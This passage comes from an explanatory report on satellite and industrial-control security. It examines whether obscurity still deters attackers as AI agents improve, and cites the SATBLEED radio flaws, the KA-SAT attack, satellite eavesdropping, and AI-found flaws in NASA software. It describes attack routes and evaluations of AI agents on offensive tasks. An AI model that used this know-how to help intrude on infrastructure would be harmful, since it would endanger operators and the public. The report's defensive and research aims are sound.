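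The same secrecy presumably hindered attackers too. The team were experts and had the owners' consent, yet they needed months of negotiation and then had to build tools for an unusual processor. The 17 satellites in the survey used eight different processor types. Willbold told Michely that "the barrier here is access", and that little else stands in the way once someone has it.

### One radio, many missions

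Three years later Abbasi and another team avoided the negotiations by studying parts that anyone can buy. Many small satellites are built from catalogue components, including the radio module that receives commands. *SATBLEED* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026) examined modules from three vendors whose products fly on more than a hundred missions, and found serious weaknesses in their firmware, protocols and overall design. The worst, which gave the paper its name, can leak the secret material that protects a mission's commands.

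A flaw in the radio is especially serious because operators cannot switch the radio off without losing the satellite, and other components usually accept whatever it passes on without checking. Such a flaw also affects owners who secured everything else, since a key check gives little protection if the radio leaks the key.

To estimate how many satellites were affected, Planta and colleagues used public recordings of the status signals that satellites broadcast. They identified 64 active missions that appeared to use the module with the worst flaw, and judged that attackers could plausibly take over 28 of them. They transmitted nothing to any satellite and did not publish the list of missions.

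The researchers call 28 missions a lower bound, partly because they had to leave out missions that encrypt or compress these signals. The bound depends on their assumption that operators use the vendor's own ground equipment and the firmware version they tested. A mission with different ground equipment might be safe. The vendors did confirm that the problems extend to other models, which suggests a higher total. About 30 missions seems a reasonable working figure for this one flaw, with a wide margin either way.

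#### Why shared parts weaken the barrier

Under the inequality from the economic case, a shared module is a more attractive target because an attacker can spread the cost of studying it over many missions. If that cost is $100,000, the top of the range that OT:ICEFALL's timings gave for a complex industrial system, it comes to about $1,600 per mission across 64 missions. An attack on a satellite with a unique radio would have to justify the whole $100,000.

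Protocols and software are also becoming standard. *Stargate* (Ramsey, Gonzalez-Cortes and López-Morales, 2026) identified 104 operational satellites that use, in some capacity, one openly documented protocol for small spacecraft. The protocol's authentication is optional and uses dated cryptography, and its design otherwise relies on everyone on the network being trustworthy. The 104 satellites probably overlap heavily with the 64 missions, because that module uses the same protocol.

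Flight software, the programs that run the craft, follows the same pattern. NASA publishes a framework that more than 40 of its missions have used. *Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a hostile component in a simulated mission. The component used only the functions that the framework offers to every part of the software, yet it could affect the whole craft, because all the parts share one memory space and any of them can restart another. The paper also reports similar trust between components in other open frameworks. The experiments began with a component that was already hostile, so they show how far an intruder could get from there but not how one would get in.

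Even a spacecraft's mechanical parts contain software. CYSAT, which runs a news service on space security, reported in 2026 that a commercial reaction wheel, which spins to turn a satellite, did not properly verify its firmware updates.

*Why is Space Cybersecurity Unique?*, a paper by Thummala, Rice and Falco from Cornell University and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the opposite situation. It contrasts waterworks, which buy the same PLCs and can copy one another's defences, with spacecraft, which it treats as bespoke designs. Both descriptions fit part of the industry. A navigation satellite may share little with craft outside its own series, whereas a small commercial satellite may have the same radio as dozens of others. Even then, each mission adapts the software that coordinates the parts, so an attacker has to relearn some of it. Small satellites are thus becoming more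 like industrial plants, where an attacker can reuse knowledge of the components but must learn how each site combines them.

### Minutes of contact, years of service

Owners on the ground can eventually replace a bad controller. A satellite's owner has only a radio link, and Thummala and colleagues derive from the geometry how long each contact can last. If a satellite at height h circles the Earth, whose radius is R, in time T, one station can see it for at most about

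contact time = T × ψ / 180°, where cos ψ = R / (R + h)

At 500 kilometres, an orbit takes about 95 minutes and ψ is about 22°, so a satellite passing directly overhead stays in view for 11 to 12 minutes if the horizon is unobstructed. Most passes are shorter, and on many orbits the satellite does not come into view.

Slow radios make this worse. At 9.6 kilobits per second, a common rate for small satellites, ten minutes of contact a day carries at most 720 kilobytes. Thummala and colleagues say a full software image is often tens of megabytes. At that rate, a 20-megabyte image would take four weeks to upload. Some images are much smaller, and the builders of the one-kilogram satellite told Willbold's team that an upload took several days to a week.

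These limits hamper the defender more than the attacker. A 200-byte command takes less than a fifth of a second to send, so a prepared attacker may need only one pass. If something goes wrong just after a satellite leaves its station's view, the operators won't learn of it for at least one orbit, and they must then wait for another pass to respond. At 500 kilometres, that delay is more than three hours, plus the time they need to understand the problem.

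Repair is also risky. On the ground, a failed update ruins a device that somebody can replace, but in orbit it may end the mission. Careful operators keep a backup copy of the software on board, but this uses scarce memory, and cheaper craft may lack one. Updating the radio is especially dangerous because a mistake can cut the only link through which anyone could correct it. These risks help explain why two of the vendors responded to *SATBLEED* by planning fixes for their next generation of modules, though one of them also promised fixes for some current models.

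Operators cannot change the hardware after launch. The chip that stores the keys will store them until the satellite dies, and Thummala and colleagues give 15 years as the length of a high-value mission. In the exposure formula from the case against obscurity, once attackers understand a flaw that cannot be repaired, the satellite is exposed for the rest of its service, whether that is three years or 15.

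Planta and colleagues see some hope in the short lives of small satellites, because better designs can replace weak ones before attackers exploit them widely. That works only if the next generation is different. The successor to the one-kilogram satellite was due to reuse most of that satellite's software, though the builders promised to fix the flaws.

### What still stands in an attacker's way

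Knowing how a satellite is designed should not be enough to command it if it has strong protections. Thummala and colleagues describe how a high-value navigation satellite may keep its keys in dedicated security hardware, change them during the mission and accept updates only from several authorised stations. Heavier craft in Willbold's survey also tended to use standard protocols, which offer tested security options. But nobody outside the industry can count how many large satellites have these protections. A 2025 White House report cited by Thummala and colleagues found broad agreement among experts that older space systems were generally built without cybersecurity in mind, and many are still in service.

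The price of a transmitter protects spacecraft much less than it once did. Willbold and colleagues note that a working ground station costs under $10,000 and that large cloud companies rent out theirs. The remaining protection comes partly from the skill required. Planta and colleagues point out that an attacker has to track a fast-moving target, correct for the frequency shift its motion causes, and supply enough power during a pass of a few minutes. Regulators may also trace someone who keeps transmitting, and a rental company presumably knows its customers. These hurdles are lowest for small satellites in low orbit and much higher for a distant craft that receives signals through a narrow beam.

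An attacker who gets a command through still needs process knowledge to do anything precise with it. Holz told Ruhr University Bochum that it "wouldn't be all that easy" to steer a satellite into another object. People worry most about a collision whose debris causes further collisions, and *Space Odyssey* warns of this scenario. Abbasi, a co-author of the paper, told Michely it was largely "Hollywood stuff." Many small satellites have no engine, so an attacker could not steer them into anything.

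Ramsey and colleagues note that a command that is routine in one phase of a mission can be unsafe in another. They built a ground-based filter that checks commands against the mission's rules, and it blocked all 11 of their test attacks while adding 1.42 milliseconds of delay. Filtering on the ground avoids the risk of changing the satellite, but it cannot stop someone who transmits to the satellite directly.

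An attacker needs much less knowledge to deprive operators of a satellite than to aim it at a target. Willbold's team could have locked operators out of the satellites it tested, or used the satellites' cameras, without calculating any orbits. The damage may also be permanent, because most satellites cannot be refueled and some cannot restart once their batteries are empty.

Specialists disagree about how much built-in safety routines would help. Thummala and colleagues argue that satellites are tested extensively before launch and already have fault protection that limits much of what a malicious command could do. Planta and colleagues are more skeptical of such protection because engineers designed it for accidents, and an intruder can deliberately work around it. None of the modules they studied had a fallback that would survive such an intruder. Fault protection probably gives an operator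 time to respond to a clumsy attacker but little to respond to an expert.

Outsiders can acquire the expertise. In 2023 the US military held the fourth Hack-A-Sat, a contest in attacking and defending satellites. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that over 700 teams took part in the qualifying round, which required both hacking and space skills. The five finalists were already well known from general hacking contests. According to ExecutiveGov's *US Military Holds 1st On-Orbit Hack-A-Sat Competition*, the final included seven challenges on a real satellite in orbit. The organisers provided the satellite and legal access to it, so the contest shows only that good hackers can learn about spacecraft when they have access.

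### No AI agent has yet faced a realistic spacecraft

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a satellite equivalent of PLCBench, or any other test in which an AI agent tried to learn and command a realistic spacecraft. The practice networks that UK AISI has described imitate an office and an industrial site. Benchmark.pl's *NASA załatała lukę w narzędziu do łączności z sondami. Pomogła AI* (2026) reports that a security company used AI in August 2026 to find a serious flaw in NASA software for communicating with spacecraft, but that software runs on the ground.

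The closest published test involved only written planning exercises. Oliveira, Teske and Matias (2026), in *A Controlled Candidate-Set Benchmark for Offline Satellite-Security Plan Decomposition*, collected 24 satellite-security cases, each with a goal such as checking whether a spacecraft verifies its commands. A model received the goal and a shuffled list of eight techniques, and had to choose the relevant ones and put them in order.

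After extra training, the largest model found 77% of the right techniques on six cases kept for testing, and 67% of its choices were right. Choosing everything on the list would have found all of the right ones, with 40% of the choices correct. When asked for only the next step in a plan, a model of the same size was right 29% of the time. These were small models that can run on a single machine, far weaker than the ones that did well on PLCBench, and the list always contained the right answers. Oliveira and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and it is almost no guide to what a frontier model could do.

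There is slightly more evidence about orbital process knowledge. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) asked AI agents to plan space missions and checked the plans with software. Several agents produced plausible plans that failed the checks or achieved little of the mission's value, and the paper advises against relying on them in real operations. This suggests that models did not yet reliably understand spacecraft operations, at least when the paper was published. But weak planning is poor evidence that a satellite is safe, because a saboteur needs to break only one of the constraints that a good plan must satisfy. *AstroMind* (2026) tests a more analytical skill, working out why a spacecraft moved.

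Researchers also want to use models for defence. *SatMend* (2026) is about AI agents that repair satellite software when ground contact is intermittent, which is when human operators are slowest.

The missing test would not be hard to build for a small satellite. Vanlyssel and colleagues ran their experiments in a NASA simulator that mimics a real mission, and Ramsey and colleagues built a virtual copy of one with real flight software. An evaluator could give an agent only the public documents, then add the command format, then the mission's schedule, and record the step at which the agent succeeds. Until someone runs this test, Keskküla's forecast of AI-led havoc in orbit within two years rests on how quickly models have learned other unfamiliar systems.

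## Does obscurity still protect satellite links and ground systems?

An attacker can spy on a satellite service or shut it down without commanding the satellite. It may be enough to listen to what the satellite relays or to break into the modems, networks and control rooms on the ground. Obscurity protects these links and ground systems much less than it protects the spacecraft, and much of the protection it gave them was gone before AI models could help attackers. In 2025 an eavesdropper needed about $650 worth of television equipment. In 2022 attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and cut off tens of thousands of the satellite company Viasat's customers.

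### Listening with a television dish

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator. It usually amplifies signals from a ground station and repeats them over an area that can be thousands of kilometres across. Companies rent satellite capacity to reach ships, aircraft and remote phone masts. Anyone in the area who points a dish at the satellite also receives the signals, so only encryption can keep their contents private.

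Equipment was the first barrier that attackers overcame. *SOK* (2020), a review of satellite security research, found that eavesdropping incidents had become much more frequent and wider in scope, and cited a suggestion that cheap software-controlled radios were largely responsible.

In *Don't Look Up* (2025), Zhang, Dai and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and the University of Maryland measured how much satellite traffic an ordinary person could now intercept. They put a motorized television dish on a roof in San Diego and recorded the signal with a tuner card. The listed parts total $650, though the paper rounds this to $600 and the university's press release gives $800. The team received signals from 411 transponders (a satellite's separate relay channels) on 39 satellites. Half of the links carried unencrypted network traffic.

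The unencrypted satellite traffic included calls and texts bound for remote phone masts, a retail chain's internal emails, the locations of military aircraft and vehicles, and repair orders from an electricity company with 46 million customers. Nine hours of one phone company's traffic contained the phone numbers of 2,711 users. According to UC San Diego's *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*, power companies and pipeline operators also used such links for remote control equipment.

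The share of unencrypted links may differ elsewhere. The team listened from one city to about 14% of the satellites that use one frequency band. They heard only the signals sent to remote sites, because the replies come down in a narrower beam. They transmitted nothing, and receiving a customer's traffic gives no control over the satellite that relays it.

#### How much expertise it took

The equipment was cheap, but reading the recordings took skill. At least ten vendors sell the terminals that use these satellites, each with its own protocols and little public documentation. Earlier researchers had thought this variety made it "difficult if not impossible" to generalise about the industry. Zhang and colleagues worked out the formats from the recorded signals alone. They identified seven protocol combinations, five of which they had not seen described in public research.

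On the 346 recordings that weren't television, the best earlier public tool recovered network traffic from 52 (15%), while the team's new decoder recovered it from 238 (69%). Unfamiliar formats had therefore been hiding many links from hobbyists and academics, who lacked the expertise to decode them. The formats probably never hid those links from intelligence agencies, since several companies already sold governments systems for intercepting satellite traffic.

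The team then published its software, so the next listener can skip most of that work. The specialised tools in CritBench similarly removed the need for models to learn substation protocols.

Publishing the decoder also helped defenders, because vendors had told the team they had no tools for checking whether their own satellite links were encrypted. Owners who found unencrypted links could turn on encryption, which many terminals already supported. The release therefore looks reasonable by Swire's test, which weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

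An AI agent could probably do some of the decoding too, since several models handled recorded traffic well in CritBench. But that traffic used substation protocols that are public standards, and nobody appears to have tested models on recordings of an undocumented satellite format.

### Why so many links were open

The title of PC Gamer's *They just really didn't think anyone would look up* suggests that the owners were relying on obscurity. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this, quoting a 2022 advisory in which the US National Security Agency described most links of this kind as unencrypted and "relying on frequency separation or predictable frequency hopping". A listener can defeat frequency separation by scanning every frequency, and predictable hopping by working out the pattern.

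But many owners seem not to have thought about eavesdroppers. Dave Levin, a member of the team, told the Maryland Cybersecurity Center that this was traffic "organizations thought was within their private network". A company may buy its connection through several layers of suppliers and never learn that part of it goes by satellite. Others had meant to encrypt, but a software update or a wrong setting had turned encryption off, and nobody noticed because everything kept working.

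Television companies behaved very differently on the same satellites.

| Protection | Share of channels that used it |
|---|---|
| Scrambling, on television channels | about 67% |
| The same kind of scrambling, on other channels | 10% |
| Encryption, on channels using the most common modern packet format | 20% |
| Network encryption used consistently, on channels where the team recovered traffic | 6% |

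Television companies have encrypted their signals for decades because they lose money when strangers watch for free. A bank or utility sees no such loss when a stranger listens, but it does see the drawbacks of encryption. Some vendors charge extra for it, it makes faults harder to trace, and the aviation supplier Panasonic told the researchers that it could use up 20% to 30% of a link's capacity. Some emergency services had deliberately left it off to make their calls more reliable.

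Nearly all the web browsing by airline passengers and phone users in the recordings was unreadable, even on unencrypted links, because websites and apps encrypt their own traffic. Traffic from large companies' internal systems was readable because the designers had assumed the network was private.

#### Who fixed their links

The researchers began warning those affected in December 2024 and published in October 2025. The paper lists 13 organisations that they alerted, directly or through Mexico's national response team. At least three organisations, T-Mobile, Walmart and the Alaskan telecoms company KPU, have since fixed the problem, which UC San Diego's team confirmed by listening again with their permission. According to heise's *US Researchers Intercept Unencrypted Satellite Communication*, other organisations were still securing their systems.

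The repair time in the exposure formula was months at most for these three companies, far less than it takes to replace a controller or a satellite. Listeners leave no trace, as with police radio, so the links may have been exposed for decades.

Outsiders know less about the links that carry commands to satellites. Planta and colleagues found no earlier research on the radio equipment at either end of these links. They think this may be because information about larger satellites is hard to get. They also note that builders routinely include diagnostic access and "clear modes" so that operators can still reach a satellite that is pointing the wrong way. An operator who encrypts commands may therefore still depend on outsiders not knowing about these fallbacks.

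### What the KA-SAT attackers needed to know

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems that used KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe. The modems belonged to several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The United States and European countries blamed Russia that May and imposed sanctions, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*.

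The attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, which lets staff connect remotely. From there they moved to the part of the network that manages customers' equipment and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. Viasat says these commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory. The satellite itself was unaffected, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

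The attackers needed neither a transmitter nor knowledge of spacecraft. They got in with general hacking skill. Managing the modems required knowledge of Viasat's system, some of which they could have learned once inside because they had access to the operator's own tools. They also needed to know what to erase. BTW Media reports that the security company SentinelOne later analysed a program for wiping modems and routers, and that Viasat agreed it was consistent with the attack.

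How long the attackers prepared is much less clear. Aerospace America traces most public knowledge of the attack to three sources: Viasat's overview, a study by a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, and an independent researcher's examination of one modem. They agree on how the attackers got in. BTW Media points out that Viasat never published its logs or a full forensic report, so outsiders can't tell how much the attackers learned beforehand. A state could have spent months preparing, so this attack is poor evidence that an amateur could have done the same.

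The damage also spread beyond the modems' owners. More than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring, according to The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN*. The attackers needed no knowledge of wind power to do this and may not have known that the turbines depended on the satellite.

### Flaws in control software

Mission-control software displays a spacecraft's telemetry and sends its commands. Many mission teams once wrote their own, but free packages with public source code are now available for both the control room and the spacecraft. Anyone can read that code, so teams that use these packages can't rely on obscurity to hide how the software works.

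At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues presented flaws that their company, VisionSpace, had found in seven open packages (*Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing*, 2025). The table counts the flaws on their slides by official severity rating.

| | Medium | High | Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-control software (3 packages) | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
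| Flight software and related libraries (4 packages) | 1 | 11 | 4 | 16 |

One team demonstrated three attacks. Two targeted control rooms and began by tricking an operator into opening a malicious link, a common technique against office workers. In the third, the attacker used a hostile ground station to run their own code in flight software. The Strategist's *Hack-proofing our space infrastructure* (2026), from an Australian policy institute, reports that the flaws could let an attacker move a satellite or crash its software.

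The two attacks on control rooms required knowledge of web security but very little knowledge of space. VisionSpace has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but the code is public, so other researchers can check these findings. The count does not show that open packages are less secure than closed ones, because outsiders cannot examine closed ones in the same way.

The severity ratings are also a rough guide to what a flaw could do to a mission. The slides list a separate analysis of CryptoLib, a NASA encryption library, that found four more flaws, including one titled "Spacecraft Hijacking" that was rated "low".

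#### A console without a login

AIT-GUI is a browser-based console that operators can use to send commands to spacecraft and instruments. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory publishes its code. In August 2026 the security company Cycode reported that the console had no login. *Critical Flaw in NASA/JPL Open-Source Spacecraft Command Software Allowed Unauthenticated Command Execution* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the software did not defend against requests forged by other websites, ignored a network restriction, and did not check file names.

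All four are common mistakes in web software. Cycode used an AI tool to flag suspicious patterns in the code, and a researcher confirmed that each one was real. Neither step required knowing how a spacecraft works. A Cycode researcher also wrote a fix with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, according to it-daily's *NASA Software AIT-GUI Allowed Spacecraft Commands Without any Login*.

Sources disagree about whether the problem is fixed. Cycode's advisory says the version released on 12 August fixes it, while an earlier entry in the US vulnerability database attributes the fix to a July change. The Hacker News then read the August version's code and found that it still accepted commands without a real login, although it now blocks forged requests from other websites and is reachable only from the local computer by default. If so, the August version is safer but still relies on strangers being unable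 to reach it.

Some users may not have the improved version. it-daily reports that the usual Python package service still offered only a release from July 2023. Nobody has reported an attack through the console. Neither advisory names a mission that uses it, so outsiders don't know which control rooms are exposed. Publishing the code does not remove this kind of obscurity, which probably gives modest protection, since an intruder who gets into a control room can see whether it uses the console.

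### What an AI analyser found in CryptoLib

CryptoLib encrypts and authenticates messages between spacecraft and the ground, a formal protection that many of the satellites in the previous section lacked. In September 2025 the security company AISLE reported a flaw that its automated analyser had found in CryptoLib. AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)* explains that part of the login code failed to check its input, so an intruder could run commands of their choice on the computer.

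A programmer introduced the flaw on 15 September 2022. AISLE reported it on 19 September 2025, a maintainer proposed a fix the same day, and a corrected version came out three days later. The maintainer wrote the fix, and the public announcement came four days after AISLE's report. The headline of Space.com's article *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* uses that four-day period but credits AI with both finding and fixing the flaw in that time. AISLE does not say how long its analyser took.

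The claim that the flaw survived three years of human review is also uncertain, because AISLE infers that several engineers probably read the code but does not know whether anyone checked this part of it for security. Human researchers were finding other flaws in the same library, and Olchawa and colleagues list seven. AISLE's plausible explanation for why this one was missed is that the dangerous input passes through several files before it does any harm, and most automated tools look at one function at a time.

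The flaw was also less dangerous than the headline suggests, because an attacker needed an account on the ground computer, or another way in, and then had to change the login settings and get someone to use them. AISLE calls the threat serious but says these conditions reduce it. Someone with that much access to a control room may already have other ways to interfere with the mission.

The case is encouraging for defenders mainly because the flaw was fixed quickly. The owners learned of it 1,100 days after it appeared and had a fix three days later. If attackers had found it on the first day, missions would have been exposed for 1,103 days before a fix existed. If attackers learned of it when AISLE reported it, missions were exposed for three days, plus however long each operator took to install the fix. A small satellite with a flawed radio may stay exposed for the rest of its service.

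An AISLE researcher chose the library, and the analyser then ran without manual help. Attackers can read the same code and buy similar tools, so one could have done the same at any time. The flaw would have been useful to them only after a break-in. The KA-SAT attack shows that determined attackers do get into ground networks, but once inside they can often do a great deal with the operator's own tools, without exploiting any flaw.

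The case is weak evidence about whether AI can learn how spacecraft work, because the analyser worked from source code and found a well-known type of mistake, as Cycode's tool did. Together, the two cases suggest that AI makes it easy to give obscure software its first serious security check. Whether that helps depends on who runs the check first and whether the owners install the fix. Operators can also use AI-assisted tools on systems already in service. SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* reports that the company Atalanta is now using such a tool on Viasat's network to show that the network can withstand attack.

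### Attackers' use of AI so far

OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed in 2024 that Fancy Bear, a Russian state group, had used language models to research satellite communications, radar and other space technology. In *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, Clémence Poirier described this as information gathering for possible attacks, though she knew of no AI-enabled attack on space systems.

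The disclosure shows what the group wanted to learn, but not whether the answers were useful or what it did with them. Russia also has its own specialists. The KA-SAT attack took place nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a state could evidently disrupt a satellite service without a chatbot's help.

Attacks on the space industry have since become more common. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 operations in 2025 by searching Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. This figure is a poor measure of attacks on satellites because it depends heavily on what attackers choose to announce and covers the whole industry, so it can include attacks on company websites and office networks.

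The war with Iran brought a further rise in attacks, which also became more sophisticated, according to Bernstein's *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (2026). Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) attributes several of the attacks to the Iranian government and reports an increase in attacks on space organisations in the Gulf.

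Some of the most disruptive interference needed very little expertise. *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2026 Space Threat Assessment*, on the website of Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems, reports that more than 1,000 ships experienced interference with satellite navigation or tracking signals in a single day. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer only has to drown them out.

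Officials now expect AI to play a larger part. Waterman (2026), in *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget*, reports that the White House has warned of attacks at AI speed and that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, has a new cyber protection office. But as of early December 2026, no published case appears to contradict Poirier's statement.

That absence means more for some kinds of attack than others. If attackers had used AI to shut down a satellite service, customers would have noticed the outage, and investigators might have found traces of the model. Using a model to decode an unencrypted link would leave nothing for the satellite's operator to find, so AI help could most easily have gone unnoticed in eavesdropping.

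## Can formal protection replace scarce expertise in time?

Engineers already know how to build controllers and satellites that outsiders cannot command even if they know exactly how the systems work, but owners may not have enough time to deploy them. Industrial devices often stay in service for 15 to more than 30 years, according to *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), an article by consultants at Booz Allen. AI models improve much faster than these devices are replaced. In February 2026 no model could get past the third step of the UK AI Security Institute's industrial practice network, and by mid-May one had completed the whole network.

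Owners can sometimes protect an old controller by adding safeguards around it instead of replacing it. The table lists the main options. Each works even against an attacker who knows the plant as well as its engineers do, but each can be bypassed.

| Protection | What a fully informed attacker still cannot do | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated industrial protocol | Forge or alter a command | Steal a key, or take over a computer that holds one |
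| Authenticated spacecraft link | Command the craft from another transmitter | Break into the control room |
| Network separation | Reach the controllers from the office network or the internet | Find a forgotten connection or a flaw in the firewall |
| One-way gateway | Send anything back through the link | Use another route, such as a USB stick |
| Independent safety system | Prevent a shutdown by tampering with the PLC | Reach the safety system as well |
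| Engineered limit | Push the process past the limit with any command | Settle for stopping the plant |

### Signed commands

A key check alone does not stop someone from recording a valid command and resending it later. The sender therefore adds a counter to each message before computing the code, and the PLC discards any message whose counter it has already seen. In larger networks, each device usually has its own private key and a certificate, a digital document that lets other devices check its signatures and expires after a set period.

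Requiring a valid key for commands would probably have stopped the attackers who connected to American PLCs from rented servers in 2026, because their copies of the makers' software would have had no key. BlackBerry's *Securing operations vs operators*, a blog post from a company that sells software for industrial devices, makes a similar claim about Industroyer, malware that cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016 by sending ordinary commands to substation equipment. That claim is less certain because the malware ran on a computer inside the grid operator's own control network. If that computer had held a valid key, the substations would have accepted its commands.

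Satellites can use the same method. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a standards body run by the world's space agencies, publishes the Space Data Link Security protocol. It adds a header with a counter and a key identifier to each block of data, and can add an authentication code at the end. The spacecraft checks these before its computer acts on the command. The additions total a few dozen bytes, which take a few hundredths of a second to send even on a slow 9.6-kilobit-per-second link, so bandwidth is a poor reason to leave them out.

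Builders can choose authentication, encryption or both, but the larger satellite that Willbold's team studied shows that encryption alone leaves a gap. Nobody appears to have published how many spacecraft authenticate their commands. Operators have reason to be cautious about these protections, because if the keys or counters on the ground and the satellite stop matching, the satellite will reject its own operators. The "clear modes" that builders routinely include may prevent such a lockout, but they also let in anyone who knows about them.

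### Separated networks

A firewall between the office and the plant passes only the traffic its rules allow, so even an attacker who knows everything about the controllers still has to get through it. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) takes its figure from Forescout, which sells products for managing network separation. The remaining segments often mix OT with ordinary office devices. A segment can be reasonably safe without full isolation, but the figure suggests that many plants have fewer barriers than their owners think.

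Firewalls also have flaws. In a 2026 SANS survey, 24% of reported incidents involved an exploited firewall or other network-edge device, according to Hinton's *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (2026).

A one-way gateway removes the risk of a misconfigured rule. In a typical design, the plant's side of an optical fibre has only a transmitter and the office side has only a receiver. Staff can watch live readings from the office, but nothing can travel back through that link, however much the attacker knows. Because nobody can send a new set point or repair a controller through it either, it suits a power station with its own control room better than a water utility that runs fifty distant pumps from one desk. It also doesn't stop attacks that arrive on equipment people carry in. Capra and colleagues report that Booz Allen traced 60% of the incidents of unknown origin at one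 global manufacturer to USB devices brought in by insiders.

### Safety systems and physical limits

Engineers rate the separate safety system of a hazardous plant by how often it fails when needed. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 1,000, an accident should happen by chance alone about once in 10,000 years.

That calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. An attacker who controls both the process and the safety system can make them fail together, so the 10,000-year figure no longer applies. Triton showed that attackers will target safety controllers they can reach. The attackers who tampered with American PLCs in 2026 disabled shutdown and alarm functions that ran in the same devices as the ordinary control program. To withstand an informed attacker, a safety system needs its own hardware and either no network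 route to it or a physical switch that blocks reprogramming.

The last protection in the table uses no computer. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to lift the spring, and no message can change that. Engineers can often find a similar physical limit for other hazards. For example, a hypothetical waterworks treats 10 million litres a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre, or 20 kilograms a day. If its dosing pump can deliver 200 kilograms a day, an intruder could raise the dose to 20 milligrams per litre. A pump limited to 40 kilograms a day would keep the dose at normal flow from exceeding 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit for drinking water. The engineer also has to check the dose at low flow.

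Engineered limits are the only protection here that addresses attackers who understand the process, because even they can't poison people with a pump that is too small to cause harm. A smaller pump costs little if the engineer chooses it at the design stage. Adding limits later requires an outage, and some processes, such as those in refineries, have to run close to dangerous conditions. Limits also do little against crude attacks that only stop the plant. An independent thermometer with its own alarm would not have kept intruders out of French supermarket refrigerators, though it might have saved some of the food.

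### Why owners have not installed them

WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that CISA interviewed operators and concluded that the technology for secure protocols was available, and that the obstacles to using it were cost, complexity and operational risk. BlackBerry describes adoption as minimal.

Operators told CISA that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes with extra licence fees. According to Help Net Security, they found the costs of network separation and monitoring easier to predict and justify. Preferring those measures makes sense for an owner with one budget, because one firewall can shield a hundred controllers, while signing requires changes to the devices at both ends of every connection.

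Speed is a constraint in a few places. An international standard for electrical substations allows certain protective messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end, and operators worried that an old processor could not sign and check a message in that time. A water tower controller that reports once a minute has enough time to do both.

Certificates trouble operators most. BlackBerry reports that nearly every operator CISA interviewed cited them as a primary deterrent, and most needed outside help to set them up. Operators feared that a certificate might expire unnoticed and a device would then ignore a critical safety message. Some considered not enforcing expiry dates at first. That seems a good tradeoff, because a message signed with an expired certificate still shows that the sender holds the private key. The owner loses some protection against old, stolen keys but keeps nearly all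 the protection against attackers who have no key.

Owners can also leave old devices unchanged and "wrap" their traffic. A gateway at each end of a link signs outgoing messages and checks incoming ones, so the PLC behind it doesn't have to do any cryptography. This method suits long radio and telephone links between a control centre and distant pumps. It does not protect the short stretch between the gateway and the PLC, where an intruder inside the site can still send any command.

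### Waiting for equipment to wear out

The slowest route is to buy secure devices only when old ones reach the end of their lives. If an owner replaces devices at a steady rate and each lasts L years, the share with new protection after t years is t / L. That assumes every new device is secure and that the owner turns the protection on.

Signing also requires devices that support it at both ends of a connection. If owners replace the two ends independently, the share of connections that can use signing is only (t / L)².

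| Service life | New devices after 5 years | Connections new at both ends | New devices after 10 years | Connections new at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 33% | 11% | 67% | 44% |
| 20 years | 25% | 6% | 50% | 25% |
| 30 years | 17% | 3% | 33% | 11% |

Owners often replace a whole control system in one project, so the true share of protected connections probably lies between the two columns. Even so, this route would work in time at most plants only if AI models stopped improving. The repair time R in the exposure formula is 20 years for the last controller to be replaced, but perhaps one year for adding a gateway or separating the network better.

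Owners who want to move faster are often tied to their suppliers. In the 2026 SANS survey, 42% of respondents said that switching automation vendors would take one to three years, and 28% said three to five. Another 6% said it would be impossible without rebuilding the facility.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Laws and standards can change what manufacturers sell, but few of them yet force anyone to replace what is already running.

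| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Published standard | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
| CISA's guidance for buyers | Published in January 2025 | Nobody |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force, with its main duties due in December 2027 | Manufacturers that sell in the EU |
| EU Space Act | Proposal | Nobody yet |

CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), written with eleven partner agencies and offices in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, lists 12 things that buyers of industrial equipment should look for. They include authenticated communication, no default passwords, and controls that withstand malicious safety commands. The guide also recommends that manufacturers include security features in every version at no extra charge, and that buyers prefer open standards. ETSI moved in the same direction when it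 published TETRA's algorithms.

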